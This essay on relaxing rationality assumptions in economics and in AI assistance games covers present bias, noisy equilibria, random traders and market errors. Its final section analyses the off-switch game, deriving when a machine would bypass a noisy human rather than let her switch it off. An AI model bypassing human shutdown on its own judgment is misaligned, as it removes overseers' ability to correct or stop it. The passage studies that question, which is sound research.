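DellaVigna shows how much this matters with a study of retirement saving by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea. When a company began enrolling every employee who did not opt out of its plan, instead of asking employees to sign up, participation rose from about 45 to about 90 percent. The standard model correctly predicts the direction of the change, because signing up takes some effort. But DellaVigna calculates that a 30-year-old who would save $6 a day, with the employer adding half as much again, should fail to sign up only if the paperwork bothered her as much as losing $13,835. Adding present bias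 alone does not help much. By his formulas, a sophisticated person with k at 0.8 who found the paperwork as unpleasant as losing $100 would put it off for about nine days at most. A naive person with the same k would never sign up if the paperwork bothered her more than losing about $6, because every day she would prefer to do it tomorrow and expect to do so.

As Rabin hoped, the extension kept the standard model as a special case and showed that the large error came from impatience combined with a wrong forecast of one's own behavior. Ericson and Laibson report that researchers who study choice over time have stopped asking whether the standard model is accurate and now ask which alternative best explains the departures from it.

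The parameter also bears on the last section's problem of using one theory both to predict what a person will do and to judge what is good for her. O'Donoghue and Rabin propose using her actual k to predict her behavior and setting k to 1 to judge her welfare. They call the welfare standard "long-run utility" and concede that economists have not agreed on it.

They also worry that their colleagues are too quick to explain behavior by present bias. Shoppers who pay extra for snacks in small packets may be protecting themselves from temptation, or they may repeatedly and wrongly expect not to want many. Estimates of k also depend on how long "now" is assumed to last. If a researcher treats thirty slightly biased daily decisions as a single monthly one, the person will look extremely impatient.

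### Noise on both sides of a game

The noisily rational person in an assistance game is another nested extension, with perfect rationality as the special case β = 0. When two such people play a game, each has to allow for the other's errors. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) built this into a new definition of equilibrium in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In this equilibrium, each player chooses moves by a noisy rule, such as the logit formula, based on expected payoffs calculated from the other player's actual, noisy behavior.

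In one version of matching pennies, two players, Row and Column, secretly choose heads or tails. Row wins 9 points if both choose heads and 1 point if both choose tails. Column wins 9 points if their choices differ.

Perfectly rational players would reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Row has to play heads exactly half the time, because otherwise Column could exploit the imbalance. Surprisingly, this is true however large Row's prize for heads is. Column has to play heads 10 percent of the time, because only then do heads and tails earn Row the same on average (9 × 0.1 = 1 × 0.9).

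| | Row plays heads | Column plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium (β = 0) | 50% | 10% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, β = 2.5 | 65% | 25% |
| People in Jack Ochs's 1995 experiment | 60% | 26% |
| Pure chance (β infinite) | 50% | 50% |

The second row of figures is easy to check. If Column plays heads 25 percent of the time, Row earns an average of 2.25 from heads and 0.75 from tails. With β at 2.5, Row then chooses heads 65 percent of the time. Column therefore expects 3.15 from heads and 5.85 from tails, and plays heads 25 percent of the time, as Row assumed. Calculating the Nash equilibrium first and adding errors afterwards would have left Row playing heads 50 percent of the time.

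McKelvey and Palfrey proved that as the noise shrinks to zero, the noisy equilibria approach Nash equilibria, but only some of them. When a game has several Nash equilibria, the extension can therefore also rule out some of the old model's predictions, because slightly noisy players would never come near them.

Adding a free parameter raises the suspicion that the model can fit anything. The chapter *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* argues that the approach restricts behavior a good deal even if the logit formula is replaced by four mild conditions on noisy choice. In the game above, we can limit how both players behave by assuming only that they choose better options more often than worse ones. If Column played heads less than 10 percent of the time, Row would favor tails, and Column would then favor heads, which is a contradiction. So Column must play heads more than 10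 percent of the time. Row therefore favors heads, which keeps Column below 50 percent. Ochs's subjects fell inside these limits.

The logit formula makes a riskier prediction, that doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving β. In this game, doubling the payoffs should cut Column's share of heads from 25 to 16 percent. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) tested predictions of this kind in similar games and found little support for them. A version that let players differ fitted better. An assistant that estimates β from someone's low-stakes choices and then applies it to her high-stakes ones relies on this poorly supported prediction.

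### When taking an assumption out leaves a gap

Present bias and noise both fitted into an existing formula. Knuuttila and Morgan doubt that this is typical of de-idealization, the general name for replacing an assumption known to be false with a more realistic one. They distinguish four kinds of work, and illustrate them with what health economists did to the abstract notion of utility:

- Concretizing means deciding what an abstract term stands for. In medicine, utility became the quality-adjusted life year, which scores a year of life from 0 for death to 1 for full health.
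- Reformulating means finding a mathematical form that people can use. The scale treats all steps of the same size as equal, which is doubtful near its ends.
- Recomposing means adding causes that the model left out, such as a patient's age and family circumstances, which also affect one another.
- Situating means fitting the model to a particular use, such as deciding about kidney dialysis in one country's health system.

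Economists started with an abstract utility function U, not with a full description of patients that they then simplified, so none of this work restores something they had once removed.

Frank Knight's all-knowing economic man shows the difficulty best. Making him realistic takes more than removing his perfect foresight. Knight divided what people don't know into risk, where they can put odds on the outcomes, and true uncertainty, where they can't. Expected utility can handle risk. But an all-knowing man never has to think, so anyone who takes away his knowledge must also give him intelligence, which Knuuttila and Morgan call a considerable problem in artificial intelligence.

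In *Defending De-idealization in Economic Modeling*, Peruzzi and Cevolani (2021) consider this pessimism largely unfounded. Their case study begins with Joseph Bertrand's nineteenth-century model, in which two firms with identical goods and costs undercut each other until the price falls to cost. They argue that two later models are de-idealized versions of Bertrand's, because each describes the same kind of market, replaces an unrealistic assumption and contains his model as a special case.

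A textbook extension of Bertrand's model shows what economists gain when this works. It places the two sellers at opposite ends of a street, with shoppers spread evenly along it. If shoppers would pay 50 cents to avoid walking the whole street, each seller charges 50 cents above cost. The markup shrinks toward zero as the street gets shorter. So Bertrand's conclusion that price equals cost is never exactly true on a real street, but it is nearly true on a short one, and the extension gives the size of the error. One case study can show that economists de-idealize models in this way, but not how often they succeed.

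Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, think the critics have set the standard too high. If de-idealizing meant returning to a complete description of the world, nobody could ever do it, since nobody has one. They ask only that a model come close, in the respects that matter for its purpose, to something more realistic. Their examples are from physics. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, assumes that molecules take up no room and don't attract one another. Johannes van der Waals's equation adds a constant for each:

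(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Setting a and b to zero recovers the ideal law. The larger equation also shows that the ideal law is a good approximation at low pressure and high temperature.

Luo and Chua also accept comparisons between models that no parameter connects. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists suspected that the singularity at the center resulted from that assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later used different mathematics to prove that singularities arise even without that symmetry. The conclusion held, although nobody had relaxed the assumption step by step.

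Economists and AI researchers have a second way to check a result about rational agents. When they don't have a more general model that contains the original as a special case, they can build a separate, more realistic model and see whether some recognizable version of the result appears there too.

### Assumptions that are meant to stay

Some idealizations, unlike Galilean ones, are not meant to be removed later. In what philosophers call minimalist idealization, a model leaves out everything that makes no difference to what it explains, so restoring the details would complicate the model without improving understanding. Knuuttila and Morgan report that the philosopher Robert Batterman finds something paradoxical in the Galilean defense, because it justifies an assumption on the grounds that the assumption will eventually be removed.

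CIRL seems to contain both kinds of assumption. In his AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell said that he and his colleagues started from the Markov decision process, a standard model for planning, and changed it as little as they could to allow for two players, only one of whom knows the goal. The hidden goal and the shared reward look like assumptions he means to keep. But he said the human's behavior "is not arbitrary or controllable" and that biology, training and upbringing limit it. An assistance game, as he described it, lets a researcher evaluate any human strategy paired with any robot strategy, so the perfectly rational strategy is one of many and can be replaced.

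If the assumption that the human is rational can be separated from the rest of the game, evidence against that assumption leaves the rest intact. Whether it can be separated depends on how the human departs from rationality.

### Relaxing the human in an assistance game

Adding noise to the model of the human changes how the machine interprets her actions and when it should let her switch it off (a later section works this out), but it doesn't change the shared reward. Even a tiny amount of noise also lets the machine make sense of someone who switches drinks, as in the coffee example, which it can't do if it assumes she is perfectly rational. If she chooses coffee twice and tea once, the probability that she prefers coffee approaches 1 as the noise parameter β shrinks toward zero.

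*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, 2016) added present bias and false beliefs to preference inference. Its simulated person walks through a town looking for somewhere to eat. In one case she heads for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted donuts from the start, she would have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop, so a model of a rational planner can explain her route only as an error. A model with present bias can explain that she preferred the café from a distance and the donut up close. A sophisticated person with the same tastes takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Evans and his colleagues also asked human subjects to explain choices like these, and the subjects, like the model, often inferred temptation or ignorance.

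Their formula for present bias differs slightly from the one above, but it also has a setting that turns the bias off. Turning the bias on changes what a machine infers in the exercise class example. Suppose the machine knows that the class costs her 6 in effort, and thinks the benefit is equally likely to be worth 8 or 2 to her. It then sees her skip the class on Tuesday. With β = 1 and no present bias, the probability that she values the benefit at 8 falls from 0.50 to 0.11. Adding present bias with k = 0.5, it falls only to 0.47, because she would probably have skipped the class even if she valued the benefit at 8.

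Her plans provide the missing evidence. If she books the class every Monday and skips it every Tuesday, the machine that assumes k = 1 has to treat each week as another accident. For a naive person, four such weeks are about 1,400 times as probable with k = 0.5 as with k = 1.

A false belief can weaken the evidence in a similar way. Suppose the machine sees her take coffee but thinks there is an even chance that she wrongly believed the tea had run out. With β = 1, the probability that she prefers coffee then rises from 0.30 to only 0.37, rather than 0.54.

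Evans and his colleagues modeled a person acting alone. When a machine helps her, present bias causes a problem that noise does not. On Monday she tells it to book the class and ignore any cancellation, and on Tuesday she tells it to cancel. In CIRL, the human and the machine share one reward function with a fixed θ. If k describes only how she chooses, and her reward is her long-run utility, going to the class is still worth 2 and the machine should keep the booking. If k is part of what she wants, her goals on Monday and Tuesday conflict, and no single θ represents both. So present bias is easy to add to the human model, but it fits the game only if the designer has already decided that the bias is a mistake.

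The model needs more rebuilding when the person does not yet know what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), by Lawrence Chan, Hadfield-Menell, Siddhartha Srinivasa and Anca Dragan, studies this case. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the paper's version, the human proposes an option, the robot decides which one to take, and only the human sees the payoff.

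Removing the human's knowledge of θ leaves the same kind of gap as removing foresight from Knight's man. The modeler has to supply experiences for her to learn from and a rule by which she learns. In CIRL, the machine could play optimally by tracking the state of the world and its probabilities for θ. Now it must also estimate what she has learned so far, because two people with the same θ will choose differently if they have had different experiences. Its own choices also affect what she gets to try. A modeler can recover the old human by making her certain of θ from the start, but that special case doesn't specify how an uncertain person learns.

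The main result is that people who do better alone do not always do better with help. Suppose a customer chooses between two cafés, and enjoys 80 percent of the drinks at one and 40 percent at the other. If she goes back after a good drink and switches after a bad one, then on her own she makes three quarters of her visits to the better café and enjoys 70 percent of her drinks. But a machine can also infer from her choices whether each drink was good. If it chooses the café for her, it can keep count, settle on the better one and bring her close to 80 percent. A customer who keeps her own tally and uses it to decide when to switch will usually do better alone. However, the machine can infer less about the last drink from each of her choices, so it may take longer to find the better café.

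The café customer gains from being informative, as the human did in the game with paperclips and staples. A version of that earlier result thus reappears, much as singularities did in the later theory of black holes. But the human in that game had to calculate what the robot would infer, whereas the café customer follows a crude habit and doesn't need to know anything about the machine.

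## When individual mistakes cancel out and when they spread

Many economists accepted that people make mistakes but doubted that they would matter in markets. A market combines the choices of thousands of people, so errors in opposite directions may cancel out. And if many people make the same error, anyone who spots it can make money by betting against it. Both arguments are sometimes right, and economists have worked out in some detail when they fail.

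### Shoppers who choose at random

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker asked how much of demand theory would remain if shoppers were irrational. The theory's best-known prediction is that people buy less of something when its price rises. Becker derived the same prediction for shoppers who choose at random among all the ways of spending their budget.

Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, sets out the mathematics. Suppose a shopper spends a random share *s* of her income *I* on coffee. If coffee costs *p*, she buys *s* × *I*/*p*. When every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, *s* averages one half, so shoppers buy *I*/(2*p*) on average. With $100 each, they average 25 coffees at $2 and 50 at $1. When the price falls from $2 to $1, one shopper in four buys less coffee purely by chance, but in Peck's simulation of 43 shoppers, average purchases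 rose from 22.7 to 42.6.

A price rise also makes people poorer, but Becker showed that the result holds even when they are compensated. Suppose coffee and everything else cost $1 a unit, and the average shopper with $100 buys 50 units of each. Coffee then rises to $2, and everyone gets an extra $50, just enough to keep buying 50 of each. Average coffee purchases still fall, to 150/(2 × 2) = 37.5, because most of the combinations shoppers can now afford contain fewer than 50 units of coffee.

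Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) warns against reading too much into this. Becker's claim holds for the slope of the demand curve, but it does not mean that the market gives people what they want. Suppose a shopper's satisfaction is √(coffee × other goods) and each unit costs $1. With $100 she does best to buy 50 of each, for a satisfaction of 50. If she splits the money at random, her satisfaction averages 39, which is as bad for her as losing about a fifth of her income. She still buys 50 of each on average, so an economist who sees only average purchases cannot tell her from a careful shopper.

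The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), thinks Becker's argument undermines welfare economics, which uses people's demand to measure how much they benefit. *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) likewise argues that without rationality, economists can still claim that markets are orderly but not that they are optimal. An assistant has to know what is good for the shopper, so the conclusion that still holds in Becker's model is less useful to the assistant than the one economists must give up.

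The argument also depends on the budget. An essay on Econlib points out that it works only where a price changes what people can afford, and that Becker went on to apply economics to many decisions outside markets. The essay also cites Israel Kirzner's 1962 objection that Becker's shoppers take prices as given, but somebody has to set those prices. Kirzner thought at least some of the people who do so must be acting with a purpose.

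### Traders who bid at random

A classroom exercise later tested Kirzner's objection. After the stock market crash of 1987, Shyam Sunder taught a course on computerized trading at Carnegie Mellon University. His students traded in a continuous double auction, in which buyers can call out bids and sellers asking prices at any time, and a trade happens as soon as a bid meets an asking price. Each buyer knew privately what a unit was worth to him, and each seller knew what a unit would cost her. The theoretical equilibrium price was between $82 and $86, and the students' prices soon settled in the low eighties.

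The students then wrote programs to trade for them and asked Sunder to enter one too. Sunder (2022) recounts in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that he and Dhananjay Gode wrote a single line of code. Their buyers bid a random amount between zero and the unit's value, and their sellers asked a random amount between the unit's cost and $200. When twelve copies traded with one another, prices varied more than the students' had but ended up close to equilibrium. The random traders also realized about 99 percent of the possible gains from trade, as the students had. Sunder and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain this, but none of the many bugs they found did.

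Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes mostly from its structure. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, summarizes the comparison behind this claim, made across five patterns of supply and demand. Human traders came close to 99 percent efficiency, and so did random traders who could not trade at a loss. Random traders who could bid anything from 1 to 200 reached at most about 90 percent, and their prices did not converge.

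Later critics asked why the prices had converged. *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) describes one market in which the keenest buyer values a unit at 140 and the cheapest seller can supply one for 30. Their trade can take place at any price in between. But the keenest buyers and cheapest sellers tend to trade first and leave. If they leave in exact order, the sixth trade is between a buyer who will pay at most 65 and a seller who needs at least 55. The price therefore ends up near the equilibrium of 55 to 60 even if nobody has learned anything.

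Brewer and colleagues removed this squeeze by immediately giving each used value or cost to another trader, which kept the range of possible prices from narrowing. When sixteen students traded under these conditions, prices still moved toward equilibrium. In one session the average price fell from 81.2 over the first 100 trades to 63.4 over the last 93, and the variance fell from 85.5 to 6.5. The random traders' prices kept varying just as widely through about 1.5 million simulated trades.

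Other work found problems even in the original setting. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that random traders' average price can miss the equilibrium by a wide margin when supply and demand are not symmetrical. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* (Gjerstad and Shachat) found that the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for a program that learned from past bids which offers were likely to succeed.

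Gjerstad and Shachat also object to the claim about efficiency. Gode and Sunder described the ban on losing trades as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat argue that refusing a bad deal is something the traders do, and is part of rationality, because no market organizer knows what a good is worth to a buyer or can stop her from bringing more money than that. The objection seems right. The experiment then shows that traders in this kind of market need almost no strategy, but they still have to know what each unit is worth to them and turn down trades that would leave them worse off. Many of the anomalies that Kahneman, Tversky and Thaler collected are failures to do this.

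### Cheap errors with expensive effects

Random errors cancel because they point in different directions. In 1985 George Akerlof and Janet Yellen studied errors that point the same way but are so small that nobody has much reason to correct them. They called such behavior near-rational, meaning that it leaves the person only slightly worse off than the best choice would.

Suppose a firm's profit depends on its price *x* according to

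profit = M − k(*x* − *x\**)²

where M is the highest profit it can make, *x\** is the price that achieves it and k is a positive number. A firm that misses *x\** by *e* loses k*e*². If every firm misses by *e* in the same direction, the average price moves by *e*. With k = 1, an error of 0.1 costs each firm 0.01 but moves the average price by 0.1, ten times as much. An error of 0.01 costs 0.0001 and moves the average by 0.01, a hundred times as much. As the errors get smaller, their effect on the market shrinks much more slowly than the firms' reason to fix them.

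A similar result holds for any smooth profit curve. The curve is flat at its peak, so a small step away from the peak reduces profit by almost nothing. The argument fails if the curve has a sharp corner at its peak, because the loss is then proportional to *e* itself.

If a market is already producing the greatest possible total benefit, a small shift in the average price reduces that benefit very little, because the total is at a peak. But Akerlof and Yellen considered firms with some power over their prices, which already charge more than would be best for their customers. A further rise of *e* harms customers roughly in proportion to *e*, while the firm that caused it loses only in proportion to *e*². In their model, some firms keep wages and prices the same when the money supply changes. These firms lose very little profit, but output and employment change noticeably.

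### Copying a mistake or offsetting it

Akerlof and Yellen's argument leaves open how fully rational firms respond to the errors of others. John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman studied this question, also in 1985, with a model that mixed sophisticated and naive people. The answer depends on whether people's choices are strategic complements or strategic substitutes. Choices are complements when others' moves make a person want to move the same way, as when a shop can charge more because its rivals do. They are substitutes when others' moves make her want to move the opposite way, as when a driver chooses the emptier of two roads.

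A simple version shows how much this matters. Suppose all shops should cut their prices by $10, but a fifth of them forget. For every dollar by which the average price is too high, a rational shop's best price rises by *r* dollars. If *n* is the share of shops that forget and *e* is their error, the average error *d* satisfies

*d* = *n* × *e* + (1 − *n*) × *r* × *d*, and so *d* = *n* × *e* / (1 − (1 − *n*) × *r*).

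| How rational shops respond | Their own price is off by | Average price is off by |
|---|---|---|
| They follow most of the shift (*r* = 0.9) | +$6.43 | +$7.14 |
| They ignore it (*r* = 0) | $0 | +$2.00 |
| They offset most of it (*r* = −0.9) | −$1.05 | +$1.16 |

When shops follow one another, the forgetful fifth of shops keeps the average price more than $7 too high, and the rational shops contribute most of the error. Each rational shop is right to do this, because it would lose money by charging the right price while its rivals charged the wrong one. Haltiwanger and Waldman found the same pattern in general, with naive people having a disproportionate influence on the total under complements and sophisticated people having it under substitutes.

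Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran tested the case of complements in an experiment published in 2001. Groups of four repeatedly set prices between 1 and 30, and each player's best price rose with the others' prices. Partway through, the experimenters cut the game's money supply from 42 to 14 and told everyone. This lowered the average equilibrium price from 18 to 6 but left equilibrium earnings, adjusted for prices, unchanged. Some groups had payoff tables in real terms, while others had tables in nominal terms, which multiplied each real payoff by the other players' average price. In the nominal tables, the old equilibrium therefore looked three times as profitable as the new one.

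Prices fell much more slowly in the groups with nominal tables. To find out why, Fehr and Tyran had other subjects play against computers that responded in a known way. These subjects adjusted quickly even with nominal tables, so the tables themselves can have badly confused only a few of them. Most of the delay in the human groups came from players who kept their prices high because they expected others to do so. Luba Petersen and Abel Winn argued in 2014 that confusing nominal with real payoffs explained less of the delay than Fehr and Tyran had thought, and the two sides still disagreed after an exchange in the same journal.

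A second experiment by Fehr and Tyran, from 2008, is more relevant to Haltiwanger and Waldman's result because it compared complements with substitutes. After an announced cut in the money supply, prices reached the new equilibrium very quickly under substitutes and slowly under complements. The subjects also forecast one another's prices more accurately under substitutes. Haltiwanger and Waldman had treated the numbers of naive and sophisticated people as fixed, but in this experiment how well people reasoned depended on whether they faced complements or substitutes.

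### When betting against a mistake is too risky

Financial markets ought to be the best place for a rational minority to correct everyone else's mistakes. If careless investors push a share above its value, others can borrow the share, sell it, and buy it back more cheaply once the price has fallen. Economists call this arbitrage. In March 2000, the network company 3Com sold about 5 percent of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers, and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should have been worth at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share. At the end of Palm's first day of trading, Palm closed at $95.06 and 3Com at $81.81. Those prices implied that the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with cash in the bank, was worth about minus $60 a share.

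Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler explained in a 2003 study of the case that anyone could see the error. But few Palm shares were available to borrow, and borrowing them was expensive. Pessimists therefore could not sell enough to bring the price down, and the gap lasted for weeks.

Arbitrage can fail even when shares are easy to borrow, because a wrong price may get worse before it is corrected. A fund that bets $10 on a price gap for every $1 of its own money loses everything if the gap widens by 10 percentage points, even if the gap later closes. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny added in 1997 that most arbitrageurs manage other people's money. Their clients see the losses and withdraw their money, so the funds have the least to invest when prices are most wrong. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management bet that the share prices of Royal Dutch and Shell, two companies that split their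 joint profits in a fixed ratio, would come back into line. In 1998 it had to abandon the bet at a loss after the gap grew.

Rational investors sometimes do better by joining in other investors' mistakes. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found in 2004 that hedge funds held large amounts of overpriced technology stocks during the boom of the late 1990s and sold many of them before each stock's price collapsed. For a while, buying technology stocks was a strategic complement, meaning that each investor gained more from buying when others bought too, and the funds with the best information helped keep prices up.

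### Why a group of rational people need not act like one

These arguments all concern mistakes, but adding people together causes a separate problem even if nobody makes any. Economists often describe a whole economy with a representative agent, a single rational person whose choices stand for everyone's. In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved results that cast doubt on this practice. Their results concern excess demand, the amount of each good that people want minus the amount they already own. If an economy has at least as many people as goods, the rationality of each person puts almost no restriction on total excess demand. It has to change smoothly with prices, stay the same if all prices double, and balance in value, since people can spend only what they have. Leaving aside prices close to zero, any pattern that meets these conditions is the total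 excess demand of some group of perfectly rational people.

Two people are enough to show what can go wrong. Ann and Ben have $12 each. Ann wants six coffees before anything else and spends the rest on tea. Ben wants six teas first and spends the rest on coffee.

| | Coffee $2, tea $1 | Coffee $1, tea $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann buys | 6 coffees, 0 teas | 6 coffees, 3 teas |
| Ben buys | 3 coffees, 6 teas | 0 coffees, 6 teas |
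| Together | 9 coffees, 6 teas | 6 coffees, 9 teas |

Each of them is consistent, but together they buy more coffee when it is expensive, and no single rational shopper with $24 could have made their combined purchases. At the first prices she could have bought the second basket for $21, and at the second prices she could have bought the first basket for $21, so her choices would imply that she preferred each basket to the other. Two of Becker's random shoppers with the same money would have bought less coffee when it was expensive, with a combined average of 6 coffees at $2 and 12 at $1.

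Economists know some conditions that prevent this. William Gorman showed in 1953 that if everybody would spend an extra dollar in the same way, a group acts like one person, however its members divide up the money. Ann and Ben would spend the extra dollar differently. Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that some distributions of income make total demand slope downward even when individual demand does not. But these conditions concern how people differ from one another, and making each person more rational does not bring them about.

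In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992), Alan Kirman argued that even when a group's choices match those of one rational person, that person can be a poor guide to the group's welfare. He described a case, due to Michael Jerison, in which the representative agent prefers one situation to another while every member of the group prefers the reverse.

Designers who let the single human player in CIRL stand for humanity, or for everyone who uses a system, are assuming a representative agent. A machine that observed only Ann and Ben's joint purchases and assumed a single, perfectly rational buyer would find no θ that explained them. If it assumed a noisily rational buyer, it would attribute the purchases to error, although neither Ann nor Ben had made one. Games with several humans, each with her own goals, avoid this assumption but raise difficulties that a later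 section covers.

### One person and one machine

An assistance game with a single human has no market, so there are no other shoppers whose errors could cancel hers, and no auction or arbitrageur limits the effect of her mistakes. The machine's response to a mistake determines whether its effect shrinks or grows.

Suppose a machine orders coffee for a user. She needs 10 bags this month, but she types 12 by mistake, and her loss is the square of the difference between what arrives and what she needs. If the machine obeyed her, she would lose 2² = 4.

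A machine that gives her message a quarter of the weight, and her usual order of 10 the rest, dampens the error:

- It orders 10 + ¼ × 2 = 10.5 bags.
- She loses 0.5² = 0.25.

A machine that takes the rise from 10 to 12 as the start of a trend, and orders ahead for two more rises of the same size, amplifies it:

- It orders 10 + 3 × 2 = 16 bags.
- She loses 6² = 36.

Bayes' rule can give the weight of one quarter. If her real needs vary around 10 bags with a variance of 1, and her typing errors have a variance of 3, the best weight on a new message is 1/(1 + 3). With that weight her loss averages 0.75 a month, compared with 3 if the machine always takes her literally. But the machine also discounts correct messages. In a month when she needs 12 bags, perhaps because she has guests, 10.5 arrive and she loses 2.25. The machine has to learn what she needs from the same messages that contain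 her mistakes, whereas someone who bets against Palm shares at least knows which price is wrong.

Akerlof and Yellen's argument also changes in an assistance game. In their model, the large harm came from the difference between the firms' interests and their customers'. That difference disappears here because both players receive the same reward. If the robot responds to an error *e* by changing its order by *m* × *e*, the human loses *m*² × *e*², which is still tiny when *e* is tiny. Small mistakes cause large losses when the robot's response jumps. In the game with paperclips and staples, if the human takes an extra 0.02 on her own turn, the robot switches to making only staples and she loses 4.08 overall.

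Averaging helps the machine, as it helped Becker, if her errors fall in both directions. Over many months, her typing errors cancel out, and the machine gets a good estimate of what she usually needs. But if she always asks for two bags too many, her average request settles at 12 instead of 10. The machine then treats 12 as normal, and giving less weight to each new message doesn't correct the error.

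She may also change her messages once she notices how the machine treats them. If she needs 12 bags and knows that the machine moves only a quarter of the way from 10 toward whatever number she requests, she can ask for 18 and get 12. But after a few months of such requests, the machine may infer that her needs vary more than it had assumed and raise the weight it gives her requests to one half. The next time she asks for 18, she will get 14.

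## The off-switch theorem when the human makes mistakes

The machine in the coffee-order example could only give a person's messages more or less weight. A more capable machine might also be able to ignore her, even when she tries to stop it. The best-known theorem about assistance games gives conditions under which a machine that shares her goals, but is unsure what they are, will let her switch it off. The proof assumes that she never makes a mistake, so the theorem is a good test of what happens to a result when researchers relax that assumption.

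### The game and the proof

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a machine a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human. It can tell her the plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Or it can switch itself off. The plan is worth U to her, and therefore to the machine, and being off is worth 0. She knows U, while the machine has only a probability distribution over it.

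*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user and estimates that the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, she has a 60 percent chance of agreeing, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

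In general, let π(U) be the probability that she approves a plan worth U. The machine's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

For the hotel, Δ is 18 − 10 = 8.

By the off-switch theorem, Δ is never negative if the human is rational. A rational human approves good plans and rejects bad ones, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. The machine would get U by acting and 0 by switching itself off, so waiting is at least as good as either for every value of U, and therefore also on average. If the machine is uncertain whether the plan is good or bad, Δ is positive, because waiting is strictly better than acting when the plan is bad and better than switching off when it is good.

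The proof works for any distribution, even when the assistant is very confident. If the assistant thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely, it is 90 percent sure that she wants the hotel. Asking is still worth 40.5, while booking at once is worth 40.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximizes expected utility can never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. In the off-switch game, the evidence is the human's decision, from which the machine learns whether U is positive. A bolt of lightning could also switch the machine off, but it would be just as likely to strike whether the machine's plan was good or bad, so the machine would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to it.

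The comparison also shows what the theorem requires of the machine. Neth points out that Good's proof covers only agents that maximize expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A machine designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes may do better to avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a sophisticated machine would have reason to doubt that it will always update exactly. Gathering the evidence must also have no downside. If the question bothers the user by more than 0.5, the confident assistant should book the hotel without asking.

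A machine that is certain of U has nothing to learn from her. If it knows that the plan is worth 10, waiting is worth 10 × π, which is less than 10 if there is any chance that she will refuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state as a corollary that a machine that is certain of U has no reason to bypass a rational human but will bypass one who might make the wrong choice.

### Random mistakes

Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car knows what it should do, and the child is unlikely to choose well. To study less extreme cases, they made the human noisily rational, so that she approves a plan with probability

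π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

They also assumed that the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². They derived a general condition for waiting to be best and plotted where it holds. With these two assumptions, the condition reduces to a short formula that does not appear in their paper. Waiting is best exactly when

β < σ² / (2|μ|)

To see why, suppose μ is positive, so the machine would act if it didn't wait. Waiting then changes the outcome only if she presses the switch. If the plan was worth −*x*, pressing it spares her a loss of *x*. If the plan was worth +*x*, she misses a gain of *x*. So for each size *x*, we need to know which of these two cases is more common.

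- According to the machine's belief, the plan is exp(2μ*x*/σ²) times as likely to be worth +*x* as −*x*.
- She is exp(*x*/β) times as likely to press the switch if the plan is worth −*x* as if it is worth +*x*.

If 1/β is greater than 2μ/σ², helpful presses are more common than harmful ones at every *x*, and the machine should wait. If it is smaller, harmful presses are more common at every *x*, and the machine should act. If the two are equal, gains and losses cancel, so Δ is zero. When μ is negative, the same argument with the signs reversed compares waiting with switching off.

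| Machine's belief about the plan | Δ at β = 0 | Δ at β = 0.2 | Δ at β = 0.5 | Machine waits if β is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, σ = 1 | 0.083 | 0.068 | 0 | 0.5 |
| μ = 1, σ = 0.25 | 0.000002 | −0.010 | −0.115 | 0.031 |

The formula matches the pattern Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe in their plots. The incentive to wait is weakest when the machine is certain and the human is noisy, and strongest when the machine is uncertain and the human is nearly rational. When μ is zero, the formula's limit on β is infinite, so waiting is best at every noise level.

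When σ is 1, a moderate amount of noise does little harm. A person with β = 0.2 rejects a plan worth 0.2 about 27 percent of the time, but she rarely makes a mistake that loses much value, so Δ falls only from 0.083 to 0.068.

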